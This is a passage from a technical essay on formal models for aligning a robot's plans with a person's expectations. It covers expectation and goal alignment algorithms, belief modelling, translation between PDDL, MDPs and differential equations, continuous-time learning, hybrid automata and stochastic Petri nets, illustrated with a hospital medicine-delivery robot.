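Their algorithm tries to recover the expectations from the reward. It assumes that the person plans perfectly, that the robot knows the person's model, and that every expectation either forbids a state or requires a visit to it. The person can't have meant to forbid a state that some optimal policy in their model visits, or to require one that some optimal policy misses. This leaves one list of states that may be forbidden and another of states that may be required. The algorithm then uses a linear program to look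 for a policy in the robot's model that satisfies both lists. If there is none, the robot asks about the states that cause the conflict. In the medicine task, it might ask "Do I need to avoid the lift?"

The experiments used five kinds of grid world, from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12. The algorithm needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, depending on the grid, and the slowest case took under four minutes. An older method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A version of inverse reward design took less than a second but broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

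The comparison with inverse reward design is weak evidence. The experimenters replaced that method's main inference step with a shortcut that used their own two lists, and the method couldn't ask questions. They also replaced the user with a program that knew the right answers. The algorithm's guarantee never to break an expectation also depends on having the correct model of the person, which the experimenters supplied.

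The framework's "planning function", which a PDDL file lacks, represents which policies the person thinks the robot will choose, so it can cover a person who underestimates the robot's reasoning. Such beliefs affect how people give instructions. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals who were early adopters of AI to describe a long project once for a colleague and once for an AI system. The participants gave the colleague broad aims but wrote detailed steps and checkpoints for the AI, because they doubted that it could infer what they meant or set its own priorities. The study didn't run the instructions, so it doesn't show whether these expectations were right.

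People's feedback depends on similar beliefs. In one simulation, people praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting such praise to the behaviour that the person believed they saw. It models a belief as a list of features, each with a strength. To calculate the feedback, it multiplies each strength by how much the person values that feature and adds the results. If the nurse never realizes that the robot wakes patients, her feedback contains no information about how much she minds. The paper proves that this ambiguity disappears if the beliefs behind the feedback linearly span all the feature combinations that can occur. The work is theoretical, and a robot would still need to know what the person believed in each case.

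### The same problem with goals

A year before *Expectation Alignment*, *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) studied the problem in classical planning. In its example, someone asks a robot for a cup of tea. The person wants good leaves but doesn't mention it, and the nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. The person also suggests fetching a ladder, climbing it, taking the good leaves and making the tea, but the robot can't climb ladders.

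The robot can still use the plan by simulating it in the person's model to see which facts would be true at the end, such as "the tea uses good leaves" and "the robot used a ladder". The true goal must include the stated goal and contain only facts from this list. If the robot can make the whole list true in some other way, it needs no further information. Otherwise it asks about single facts, such as whether using the ladder matters, starting with those whose answers are likely to settle whether the task is possible.

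The tests covered 25 problems from five standard planning domains. The experimenters removed one fact from each goal and made the human's model by deleting random preconditions and effects. In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot did not need to ask any questions, because it could achieve everything the person expected. The hardest problem took an average of 29 questions out of a possible 55. In the block-stacking problems, the robot had to ask about almost every fact. As in the later experiments, no people took part.

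Each formalism made a different part of the problem easy. In the planning version, which describes states with facts, the person's suggested plan gives a short list of possible goals that an ordinary planner can test. The questions are also easy to understand. "Do you mind if the robot doesn't use a ladder?" is clearer to most people than a question about one cell of a 121-cell grid. But this version has no probabilities, and it can limit how often something happens only by adding facts that keep count. The MDP version can represent such limits directly. Its linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but someone has to list the states. The planning version has a short description, but deciding whether the robot can succeed within a given number of questions is PSPACE-hard.

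The two definitions also differ in strictness. A goal is misaligned if even one plan that achieves it, however long, misses the true goal, whereas a reward is misspecified only if an optimal policy breaks an expectation. The request for tea would therefore count as misaligned even if the good leaves were nearest and the robot would never use the others.

Someone could change the surroundings instead of asking questions. In *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) count the facts that differ between the end state a person expects and the one the robot reaches. They then look for the easiest changes that keep this count low. In their example, a person expects a robot to water plants with a watering can, but it uses a hose, soaks the heat lamps and starts a fire. Removing the hose prevents this. The hospital could similarly keep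 enough trolleys out of the corridor for 90 per cent of attempts to succeed. The nurse would then be right about the corridor, and the robot would take it.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To explain the lift, the robot needs to estimate what the nurse believes about the robot. This estimate is a belief about a belief about a belief, one level deeper than the models Zahedi and colleagues list. They leave out deeper levels because people rarely reason through many levels and most existing research avoids them.

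To let a modeller write one level in PDDL, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* adds an operator, `believes`:

```
(believes nurse (clear corridor))
```

The `believes` operator can contain only an ordinary PDDL sentence, so it can't contain another `believes`. This version of the language therefore can't express "the robot believes that the nurse believes the corridor is clear", although other epistemic logics can.

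The paper's method for inferring goals and situations from behaviour then assigns the sentence a probability. A probability of 0.9 means that the observer is 90 per cent sure the nurse believes the sentence. This notation cannot express the nurse's own belief that an attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers tested the method with 100 people, who watched a player collect keys and open doors to reach a gem, and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.92, compared with 0.19 for a model that ignored the player's goals and actions. Because the model assumes that the player knows the environment perfectly, the experiment provides no evidence about false beliefs such as the nurse's.

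Interactive POMDPs represent both kinds of uncertainty. They extend the state of a POMDP with a model of the other agent, including its beliefs and goals. If the other agent also models the first, the beliefs are nested. To keep the nesting finite, the modeller sets a lowest level, where an agent doesn't model other agents and treats their actions as part of the environment.

Suppose the robot gives probability 0.7 to a nurse who thinks 90 per cent of attempts succeed and 0.3 to one who thinks half do. The first kind asks "Why the lift?" 80 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. If the nurse asks, the probability that she is the first kind rises to (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 0.95. The robot can then weigh giving a short explanation against leaving her confused, just as it compares routes.

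This expressive power makes planning harder. A robot that considers 10 possible nurses, each of whom considers 10 possible robots, must track 100 combinations, or 1,000 with another level. It must also solve the other agents' planning problems to predict what they will do. For a single explanation, editing one probability takes much less computation.

### What people's own task models look like

So far, engineers have chosen the formalism for the human's model. Experiments on how people plan give some evidence about what such a model should contain.

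Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, describe a task as an MDP whose transition probabilities come from separate causes and effects, such as bumping into a particular obstacle. A person plans with only some of these, a selection that the paper calls a construal. The value of a construal is how well the resulting plan works in the real task, minus a cost for each effect included:

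value of construal c = U(plan made with c) − (number of effects in c)

In the medicine task, a nurse planning the route could leave out the possibility of a blocked corridor. She would then choose the corridor and take 4 minutes on average. If she included that possibility, she would choose the lift and take 3. She should include it if thinking about it is less of a burden to her than a one-minute delay. Otherwise the simpler model is better for her, although it gives the slower route.

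In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles per maze. Afterwards they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include. In another experiment, 78 people had to recall where obstacles had been. Some mazes had an obstacle that was far from the best path but important for choosing it. These mazes tested the theory against the simpler idea that people remember what they pass. The theory explained people's memory better than any of ten alternatives, which included standard search methods and visual cues.

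These results concern which effects people include. They don't show that people represent tasks as MDPs, because the researchers assumed an MDP. Ho and colleagues also leave open how people find a good construal without first considering the full task. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) offers one answer. In its model, a person starts simulating a path, looks where the simulation leads and adds an object only when it seems to matter. The model makes useful predictions while including only a small share of the objects.

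This changes what the robot should tell the nurse. She may know that the corridor is often blocked but have planned as if it never was, because she didn't think of it. If asked how often it is blocked, she might answer correctly. The robot would then only need to remind her, since correcting her probability would address a false belief she doesn't hold.

Pouncy, Tsividis and Gershman (2021), in *What Is the Model in Model‐Based Planning?*, tested the form of people's models more directly. To learn how people cope when a familiar kind of task changes, they gave the same planning method different kinds of task representation and compared its behaviour with people's in new grid-based video games. The results favoured rules about objects and the relations between them. An example would be "a robot can pass through any door it has a key for", which applies to a door the person has never seen.

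That is much closer to a PDDL action schema than to a table of numbered states. It is evidence for describing the human's model in terms of objects and relations, but not for leaving out probabilities, since RDDL and PPDDL can attach them to the same kind of rule. Both lines of research used small games, and people did not predict a robot in either. For the nurse, the results suggest a short model with a few rules about corridors and lifts, plus a probability for the corridor, since her judgement of the lift depends on that probability.

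## Translating a task from one formalism to another

A nurse may think about a robot's delivery in terms of a few rules, while the robot plans it with an MDP and steers using differential equations. Comparing their models, or running a planner on a task written in another formalism, requires translation. Checking only that the new version has a solution exactly when the old one does is far too weak a test of a translation.

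Suppose a program searches for a plan for the medicine task. If it finds one, it writes a new file with a single action, "deliver", whose effect is the goal. If no plan exists, it writes a file with no actions. The new file has a plan exactly when the old one did, but it contains nothing about corridors or lifts. Nebel points out that if such translations were allowed, all planning formalisms would have the same expressive power.

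The differences don't show up in complexity classes either. Nebel compares planning languages ranging from basic STRIPS to one with conditional effects, arbitrary logical formulae and incomplete state descriptions. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for all of them.

### A stricter test

Nebel's alternative is a compilation scheme, which must translate the actions without seeing the start or the goal. In PDDL terms, it rewrites the domain file once, and the result must work for every problem file. It may add bookkeeping facts, but it can translate the facts in the start and goal only one at a time. The new description can be at most polynomially longer than the old one. The translation can take any amount of time, because the aim is to find out what the target language can express concisely.

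Nebel then grades schemes by how much longer the plans become. A scheme preserves plan size exactly if it adds at most a fixed number of steps, and linearly if the new length is at most a fixed multiple of the old length plus a fixed number of steps. It preserves plan size polynomially if the new length is at most a polynomial in the length of the old plan and the size of the old task.

Nebel's running example is LaTeX, a program that typesets documents. In PDDL, the action of running it would look like this:

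```
(:action latex
  :precondition (tex)
  :effect (and (aux) (idx) (dvi) (log)
    (when (bbl) (citations-ok)) (when (not (bbl)) (not (citations-ok)))
    (when (ind) (index-ok))     (when (not (ind)) (not (index-ok)))))
```

The action needs a source file and always produces four other files. The citations are correct only if a bibliography file, `bbl`, already exists, and the index is correct only if an index file, `ind`, already exists.

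Without conditional effects, the modeller needs four plain actions, one for each combination of the two files' states. Replacing an action that has ten independent conditions takes 1,024 plain actions. The plans stay the same length, but the description grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so this translation isn't a compilation scheme.

Splitting the action into small steps can avoid the growth. The first step checks the precondition. The next steps test the conditions one by one and record which effects should happen, and the remaining steps then carry out those effects. The effects have to wait because an early one could change a fact that a later condition tests. Each original step becomes at most 3 + 2m steps, where m is the number of conditional effects. Ten conditions like LaTeX's give 20 conditional effects, two for each condition (one per answer), so one step becomes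 at most 43. The description needs about 100 actions instead of 1,024.

No scheme can translate away conditional effects with only linear growth in plan length. Suppose one action copies the record of which of 30 patients have had their medicine into a blank backup. There are about 1.07 billion possible records. A translation with 100 actions and at most 4 steps would allow only about 101 million plans, so the same plan would have to copy at least two different records. But a plan without conditional effects always writes the same facts, so it would get at least one of those backups wrong. With enough patients, the same argument rules out any fixed number of steps with any polynomial number of actions.

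Nebel's main results, with the assumptions behind them, are:

| What the translation removes | Growth in plan length | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" in preconditions | None | None |
| Conditional effects | Polynomial is enough, linear is not | None |
| General formulae in preconditions | Polynomial is enough, linear is not, even if the target has conditional effects | None |
| Incomplete states combined with general formulae | Even polynomial is not enough | The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse |

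The result for general formulae relies on a theorem about circuits that Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984. Nebel shows that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can check any plan with a fixed number of steps and conditional effects. Unless such circuits are extremely large, they can't compute some things that a short formula can, such as whether an odd number of beds are occupied.

Only the last result depends on a conjecture. An agent with incomplete knowledge of the state can take an action only if the precondition holds in every state that fits what it knows. Checking this can be as hard as checking that a formula is always true. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. A polynomial scheme would make part of this hierarchy collapse into a single class, which Nebel considers very unlikely.

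A translation that causes polynomial growth in plan length may be of little practical use. Nebel observed that planners at the time failed on plans well short of 100 steps. A 43-fold increase turns a ten-step plan into one of up to 430 steps. Speck later studied compilability for derived facts and for costs that depend on the state, and concluded that planners should support such features directly.

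These theorems compare planning languages. Nebel says we can't infer from them how long a description would be in a different kind of formalism, such as propositional logic. When translating between PDDL, MDPs and differential equations, one can still ask how long the description becomes and what happens to the solutions, but one also has to ask what information is lost.

### From classical planning to an MDP

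Boutilier and colleagues treat classical planning as a special case of an MDP. Each possible set of facts becomes a state, each action leads to its one outcome with probability 1, and the task ends when the goal is true. If the MDP keeps the planning task's action costs, the best policy follows a plan with the lowest total cost.

This translation keeps all the information but can be less compact. For the 30-patient record, an MDP with listed states needs about 1.07 billion rows for each action, and adding one patient doubles that number. Separate rows also replace the single action schema that covered every patient.

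Boutilier and colleagues explain why listing states is less of a problem in operations research than in AI planning. In operations research, an analyst often designs a small set of states by hand, leaving out whatever seems irrelevant. AI planners are meant to solve tasks from users without that expertise, so they can't assume someone has done this.

The modeller can keep the description compact by defining the MDP with variables. A PPDDL file defines an MDP, and PPDDL extends PDDL, so a basic PDDL file already describes an MDP concisely. The engineer can then add the corridor's 0.5 without listing any states. If the task also has rules about the order of events, a reward machine can supply the memory needed to track that order. But a short file doesn't guarantee a short solution, since a policy written out for every state of the 30-patient record would still have 1.07 billion entries.

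### From an MDP to classical planning

Translating a probabilistic task into a deterministic one means removing the probabilities, which planning researchers call determinisation. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes two ways to do it. Single-outcome determinisation keeps one outcome of each action, such as the most likely one. All-outcomes determinisation turns every outcome into a separate action, so the planner can choose which outcome occurs.

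In the medicine task, the second method gives the planner two corridor actions, "get through" and "come back", which take 2 minutes each. The planner chooses "get through", as it did with the PDDL file that modelled the corridor as open, and would do so even if only 1 per cent of attempts succeeded. A robot that kept replanning would then take 200 minutes on average instead of 3, and even longer if the chance of success were lower. In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) state more generally that determinised plans can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

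Even so, determinisation has done well on competition problems. FF-Replan gives the determinised task to a fast classical planner, follows the plan until something unexpected happens, and then plans again. The single-outcome version won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004. In an unofficial run on the 2006 problems, the all-outcomes version had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine domains.

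These results depend on whether the planner can recover from a failure. FF-Replan did well on the 2004 block-stacking and box-delivery problems, where a failed action set it back only a little. Both versions failed most trials in the domains where a mistake could make the goal unreachable, although in one of these, where blocks could explode, all the other planners failed completely. Yoon and colleagues found that such dead ends were easy to avoid in many of the 2006 problems that had them. The competitions therefore show that a fast planner is useful, but they are weak evidence that a robot can ignore probabilities when failure is permanent.

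Keeping only the most likely outcome doesn't solve the problem. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) reports that several outcomes often have similar probabilities, and that a model may split the expected outcome into variants that differ only in irrelevant details. Suppose the robot gets through the corridor on the left side 30 per cent of the time, gets through on the right side 30 per cent of the time, and finds it blocked 40 per cent of the time. The most likely single outcome is "blocked", although the robot gets through 60 per cent of the time.

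Determinisation also hides the value of preparing for another outcome. *POrTAL* (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on the kitchen table. The best plan is to check the table on the way to the desk. FF-Replan generally goes to the desk first and has to come back if the cup isn't there.

Pineda and Zilberstein restore some of the odds with a reduced model. The engineer labels some outcomes of each action as exceptions, and the planner uses the full probabilities until a set number of exceptions has occurred. After that, it assumes there will be no more. If "come back" is the exception in the medicine task, the numbers are:

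| Exceptions the planner allows for | Expected time by corridor | Time by lift | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | Corridor |
| 1 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | Either |
| 2 | 3.5 minutes | 3 minutes | Lift |

Allowing for two exceptions is enough to find the right route here. The planner has to add a count of exceptions to the state, but it may still consider fewer situations than in the full model, because it ignores any that could arise only after more than two exceptions.

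Determinisation can also make the description longer. In the earlier example of a machine spraying ten parts, all-outcomes determinisation produces 1,024 actions, the same number as removing ten independent conditions did. Röger and Keller (2018) note in *Planning and Optimization* that accepting polynomially longer plans can avoid this growth. They consider determinisation well suited to actions that either succeed or fail, and to tasks where the probabilities are unreliable.

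### From motion to an MDP

The engineer turns the last 2 metres into a finite MDP by dividing distance and speed into cells. With cells of 1 cm and 1 cm/s, distances up to 2 metres and speeds up to 2 m/s give 200 × 200 = 40,000 cells, which a computer can handle easily. In three-dimensional space, position and velocity together have six dimensions, so a grid with 100 intervals per dimension has 10¹² cells. Storing one eight-byte value per cell takes 8 terabytes.

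The grid also changes the motion. A robot moving at 5 cm/s covers half a cell in a time step of 0.1 seconds. If the model rounds this down, the robot never moves, and rounding it up doubles the robot's speed. The modeller can instead give the robot a 50 per cent chance of moving one cell. This makes the average speed right but adds randomness that the real robot doesn't have. After 10 seconds, the modelled robot has covered 50 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cm.

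Finer grids reduce such errors. In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) mention a 1998 method that provably converges to the solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation as the grid gets finer, but it is impractical for high-dimensional problems.

The engineer also has to adjust the discount factor when changing the time step. As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With a γ of 0.99, that is 100 steps, or 10 seconds if each step lasts 0.1 seconds. If the engineer shortens the step to 0.01 seconds but keeps γ at 0.99, the robot looks only 1 second ahead, although its approach to the nurse takes about 6 seconds.

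### When the time step shrinks

Very short steps cause a further problem for robots that learn by trial and error. Many of these robots learn action values and compare them to choose an action. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward or cost of taking action a for one step in state s and then following a given policy.

In the approach to the nurse, the best total cost from 1 metre away was 2. If the robot stands still for one time step of h seconds before approaching, the cost rises to 2 + h:

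| Time step | Approach at once | Stand still for one step first | Difference divided by the time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 seconds | 2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.001 seconds | 2 | 2.001 | 1 |

Tallec and colleagues prove that, for smooth enough tasks, the difference between an action's value and the state's value shrinks at least in proportion to the time step. A learned estimate that is off by 0.02 still shows that standing still is the worse action when the step is 0.1 seconds, but not when it is 0.001 seconds. In the limit of a zero step, all actions in a state have the same value. An exact calculation could still rank the actions at any step above zero, so the failure at small steps comes from approximation error.

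Baird identified this problem in 1994 and proposed learning the difference divided by the time step, which stays at 1 in the table. Tallec and colleagues proved that this quantity has a limit that still helps to choose actions, and built a deep-learning method on it. They compared it with a standard method on five simulated control tasks, averaging over five runs. The new method performed well across different time steps on three tasks, while the standard one became worse or less reliable on several as the steps shrank. Noise obscured the result on a fourth task, and the new method was not clearly robust on the fifth.

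A common way for a robot to explore is to pick a random action in a fixed share of its steps. If each step lasts a millisecond, the random actions average out and the robot hardly explores.

Later work extended Baird's idea to systems with random disturbances. Jia and Zhou defined a function q, the rate at which an action changes the expected return, and learned it together with the value function. Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, argues that it is hard to learn both reliably in one large optimisation, and updates them in turn instead. This method outperformed earlier continuous-time methods and leading discrete-time ones on simulated control tasks with irregular time steps. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) gives a counterpart of Q-learning with convergence guarantees that hold however short the time step is.

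The usual definition of q requires a smooth value function, but the value function for the earlier choice between two doors isn't smooth. *Continuous-Time q-Learning with Nonsmooth Value Functions* (2026) addresses such cases.

Even with a suitable method, a shorter step isn't always better. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm...* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that shorter intervals bring the model closer to continuous time but can increase the statistical error for the same number of samples. Suppose random disturbances shift the robot by about 1 cm in a second. Over 0.01 seconds, they shift it by about 0.1 cm, which causes an error of about 10 cm/s in the measured speed. The engineer would need 100 times as many samples to estimate the speed as accurately as with one-second intervals.

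### Comparing how hard the problems are

Solving an MDP with listed states takes polynomial time, whereas classical planning is PSPACE-complete. This looks impossible, because classical planning is a special case of an MDP and a special case can't be harder than the general problem. The explanation is that the two results measure the size of the input differently, one by the number of states and the other by the number of facts. The comparison makes sense only within a row of this table:

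| How the task is written | Classical planning | MDP with no limit on steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every state listed | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| States described by facts or variables | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

A search that visits every state of the 30-patient record once takes about 1.07 billion steps. That number is proportional to the length of a list of all the states, but exponential in the number of facts. The computer does the same work in both cases, and the running time looks short relative to the list only because the list is a much longer input.

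The same is true of grids, where an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of cells is exponential in the number of dimensions. The earlier task with 12 state variables is easy to solve as linear equations with quadratic costs, but on a grid it becomes an MDP with 10²⁴ states. The polynomial-time guarantee still applies, but no computer could store that many states.

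## Joining events, chance and continuous change in one model

Dividing the last 2 metres into cells lets an MDP represent them, but it adds states and distorts the motion. The alternative is a formalism that keeps the differential equation and can also represent events and probabilities.

The medicine task combines events, chance and continuous change once the nurse can leave. Suppose she leaves the bedside after 10 minutes on average, at a constant rate, and the delivery fails if she has gone. The robot has to choose a route, the corridor may be blocked, and the approach takes 6.3 seconds under the speed limit. The robot finds her about 73 per cent of the time if it takes the lift and 69 per cent if it keeps trying the corridor. If she leaves after 1 minute on average, these figures fall to 4.5 and 6.5 per cent, so the corridor becomes the better choice. An MDP needs a grid to represent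 the approach, PDDL cannot represent the probabilities, and a smooth differential equation cannot represent the choice of route.

### Hybrid automata

A hybrid automaton is a graph of modes, each with its own differential equations. The medicine task has five modes: at the store, in the corridor, in the lift, approaching and delivered. A switch between modes has a guard, the condition for making the switch, and may reset some variables. In the corridor mode, a clock runs until it reaches 2 minutes. The automaton then switches either to the approach, with the distance x set to 2, or back to the store. During the approach, x follows x′ = −0.5x until it reaches 0.1.

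A basic hybrid automaton has no probabilities. It represents the two results of a corridor attempt as two switches that may happen, and it represents the robot's choice of route in the same way. It therefore suits questions about what is possible, such as whether the robot can ever exceed 0.3 m/s within 1 metre of the nurse. In this example the robot can, because it passes the 1-metre mark at 0.5 m/s.

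Questions of this kind are called reachability questions, and no algorithm can answer them for every hybrid automaton. The proof, like the one for planning with unrestricted numbers, shows that the automaton can imitate any computer program, and it needs only two stored numbers to do so. A variable stores the whole number n as 1/2ⁿ, so halving the variable adds one to n and doubling it subtracts one. To double the variable, the automaton lowers it to zero at rate 1 while raising another variable from zero at rate 2.

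Restricted classes are easier, but the line between decidable and undecidable is thin. Henzinger and colleagues drew much of it in the 1990s:

| Class | Restriction | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | Every variable is a clock, and guards compare clocks only with constants | Decidable |
| Timed automata with a stopwatch | The same, but one clock can pause | Undecidable |
| Initialised rectangular automata | Each variable's rate stays within a fixed range, and a switch that changes the range also resets the variable | Decidable |
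| General hybrid automata | None | Undecidable |

The minutes of the medicine task fit a timed automaton. The robot's approach fits neither decidable class as written, because its speed depends on its distance. The engineer can replace the speed equation with a range of speeds. Without the speed limit, the robot moves at between 1 and 0.05 m/s as it goes from 2 metres to 0.1 metres away, so the approach takes between 1.9 and 38 seconds. Splitting the approach into two modes at the 1-metre mark narrows this to between 2.8 and 20 seconds, and the true time is 6 seconds. If every time in the range meets a deadline, the robot meets it too, but this check would reject a 10-second deadline that the robot always meets.

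### Processes and events in PDDL+

PDDL+, which Fox and Long published in 2006, brings this kind of model into the planning language. They defined its meaning through hybrid automata. The approach takes one process and one event:

```
(:process approach
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (approaching)
  :effect (decrease (distance) (* #t (* 0.5 (distance)))))

(:event arrive
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (approaching) (<= (distance) 0.1))
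  :effect (and (not (approaching)) (delivered)))
```

The symbol `#t` turns the effect into a rate of change. The robot's only action is to start approaching. The process then runs as long as its precondition holds, and the event happens as soon as its own precondition becomes true. The arrival time follows from the equation, so the engineer doesn't have to supply a duration as they would for a durative action.

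PDDL+ still has no probabilities, so it can't model the nurse leaving at a random moment. Planning in PDDL+ is undecidable in general, for the same reason that reachability in hybrid automata is.

### Petri nets and air traffic

Stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets include chance. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which fire by removing tokens from some places and putting tokens in others. For example, a token in the place "store" could mean that a robot is in the store. A transition can fire only when its input places hold the tokens it needs.

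The extended nets come from air-traffic research at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, where engineers wanted to estimate the probability of a mid-air collision but couldn't do it by counting collisions, which are far too rare. Blom, Bakker and colleagues add in *Collision Risk Modeling of Air Traffic* that checking each part separately isn't enough, because safety depends on how people, procedures and technical systems interact. *Dynamically Coloured Petri Nets for Air Traffic Management Safety Purposes* (Everdij, Blom and Klompstra, 1997) presented an early version of the nets, and Everdij and Blom later added random disturbances to the motion.

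Everdij and Blom (2010) give a small example in *Bisimulation Relations Between Automata, Stochastic Differential Equations and Petri Nets*, in which an aircraft's engine and navigation system each fail and recover at random. The aircraft follows one equation of motion when both work and another when either has failed. The modeller builds a small Petri net for each part, then connects the nets.

The finished net has seven places. The equivalent automaton has eight modes, one for each combination of engine working or not, navigation working or not, and aircraft landed or not. With ten such systems instead of two, the net would need 23 places and the automaton 2,048 modes.

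Such a net makes the model shorter but doesn't let the modeller express more. Everdij and Blom show that, under a few conditions, the net can be converted into an automaton with random switches and noisy equations, or back again, without changing the probabilities of what happens. Large nets can have duplicated arcs and transitions and cluttered connections, which Everdij, Klompstra and colleagues had to deal with in *Compositional Specification of a Multi-agent System by Stochastically and Dynamically Coloured Petri Nets*.

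### A gas supplier's tank

ARIA's *SDCPNs* (2026) builds up such a net one feature at a time. The start-up HASH wrote the post for the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the example, a supplier keeps customers' tanks filled with liquid gas and decides when to send a tanker.

The first version is a plain net with one customer. The tank holds up to 54 units of nitrogen and starts with 42. Gas leaves one unit at a time, when the customer draws it or when it boils off. The supplier orders a load of 12 units when the tank is down to 15, and up to two loads can be on order at once. If the tank runs dry, the customer's production stops until gas arrives.

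This net has finitely many states, so a program can list them all and determine what is possible. For example, it can show that the relief valve, which opens when the tank is full, never opens. Even if the supplier orders two loads at 15 units and both arrive before anyone draws more gas, the tank reaches only 39.

In a variant of the model, the supplier orders a load after every 8 units the customer draws, whatever the tank's level. Suppose the tank holds 10 units, nothing is on order, and the customer has drawn 3 units since the last order. The customer then draws 3 more while 7 boil off. The tank is now empty, and the customer has drawn only 6 units since the last order. The supplier won't order until the customer draws 2 more, but the customer can't draw anything until a load arrives. No transition can fire, so production never restarts. Reordering by level avoids this deadlock because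 the level also falls when gas boils off.

The plain net shows that the deadlock is possible but not how likely it is. It doesn't represent time, so it even allows the customer to empty the tank while the tanker waits at the depot.

Random firing times add timing to the model. Each transition that can fire is given a random delay, and the one with the shortest delay fires first. At one point the customer withdraws gas at a rate of 0.80 units per hour, gas boils off at 0.16 units per hour, and the tanker arrives at a rate of 1/6 per hour. The next event is then a withdrawal by the customer 71 per cent of the time.

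The model can now estimate how often a tank runs dry when two customers share one tanker. In this version, the busier customer's reorder level is 16 units, which last about 17 hours. If the tanker has just set out for the other customer, it may need 9 hours to get there, 4 to return and 6 to reach the busier customer, or 19 in total.

These random delays follow an exponential distribution, which fits journey times poorly. With a mean of 6 hours, 8 per cent of journeys would take under half an hour and 5 per cent would take over 18 hours.

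Tokens can also carry data, called colour. Each tanker's token records which gas it carries, and a guard stops a nitrogen tanker from filling an oxygen order. With three customers and three tankers, the supplier can ask whether the mix of tankers matters more than their number. According to ARIA, converting one nitrogen tanker to oxygen can eliminate the oxygen shortage.

Ordinary differential equations then let a token's data change while the token stays in its place. One token holding the tank's level and pressure replaces the stack of single units. When the pressure reaches 8, the relief valve opens and 0.4 units of liquid escape. A fuller tank runs dry less often but vents more gas, and the model can now measure that trade-off. The same feature gives tankers realistic travel times. The net draws a time, stores it on the tanker's token and counts it down to zero.

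The last feature, stochastic differential equations, adds noise:

dx = f(x, p) dt + σ(x, p) dB

The function f gives the average rate of change, p contains constants such as flow rates, dB is a small random disturbance, and σ sets its size. The gas net doesn't use the random term because its customers draw gas at a constant rate. A second model, of eight delivery trucks, uses it for road conditions, which drift at random and change how fast brakes, engines and tyres wear. The most worn part sets each truck's breakdown rate, so the operator can use the model to estimate how often trucks will break down under a given servicing rule when roads and weather vary.

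These models illustrate the method and are not evidence about real suppliers. In the gas net, for example, HASH exaggerated how often the supplier's own plant fails so that the failures show up in simulation.

### The medicine task as a net

In the hospital net, one token represents the nurse and another represents the robot. The robot's token carries two numbers, the minutes left on the robot's current leg of travel and its distance from the nurse.

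| Transition | When it fires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take corridor | At once, if the policy selects it | Robot in the corridor, 2 minutes left |
| Take lift | At once, if the policy selects it | Robot in the lift, 3 minutes left |
| Leave corridor | At 0 minutes left | Approach from 2 metres with probability 0.5, otherwise back to the store |
| Leave lift | At 0 minutes left | Approach from 2 metres |
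| Nurse leaves | At random, at a rate of 0.1 per minute | Nurse away |
| Hand over | At 0.1 metres, if the nurse is at the bedside | Medicine delivered |

All parts of the net share one clock. If it counts minutes instead of seconds, the approach equation x′ = −0.5x becomes x′ = −30x, and the speed limit of 0.3 m/s becomes 18 metres per minute. A noise term could represent the effect of an uneven floor.

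To add a second robot, the modeller only has to put another token in the store. If the lift holds one robot at a time, the modeller also adds a "lift free" token that each ride removes and later returns, so the second robot has to wait. An MDP with listed states would need a state for every combination of the two robots' positions and remaining minutes.

### Where the objective and beliefs go

The formal definition by Everdij and Blom has twelve elements, such as places, arcs, equations and delay rates, but none is a goal, a reward or an agent. If the engineer leaves out the policy, both routes are open at once, and the net's rule for such conflicts gives each a probability of one half. The robot then averages 3 minutes 20 seconds per trip, which is slower than always taking the lift.

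The gas net contains a policy, the rule to reorder at 15 units, but no measure of whether 15 is a good choice. The supplier would have to simulate several reorder levels and decide separately how much a stopped production line matters compared with vented gas.

*Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (2025) cites other kinds of net that include decisions, such as Markov decision Petri nets (2007) and stochastic decision Petri nets (2023). ARIA's programme currently plans to put the dynamics in a model and the requirements in a separate specification (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026). A specification could limit the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing.

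Beliefs need similar care. The 0.5 in the hospital net is the engineer's belief about the corridor. To represent the nurse's belief that 90 per cent of attempts succeed, the engineer can write a second net or put 0.9 on the nurse's token and make her decisions depend on it. But the definition doesn't distinguish numbers that represent beliefs from numbers that represent distances.

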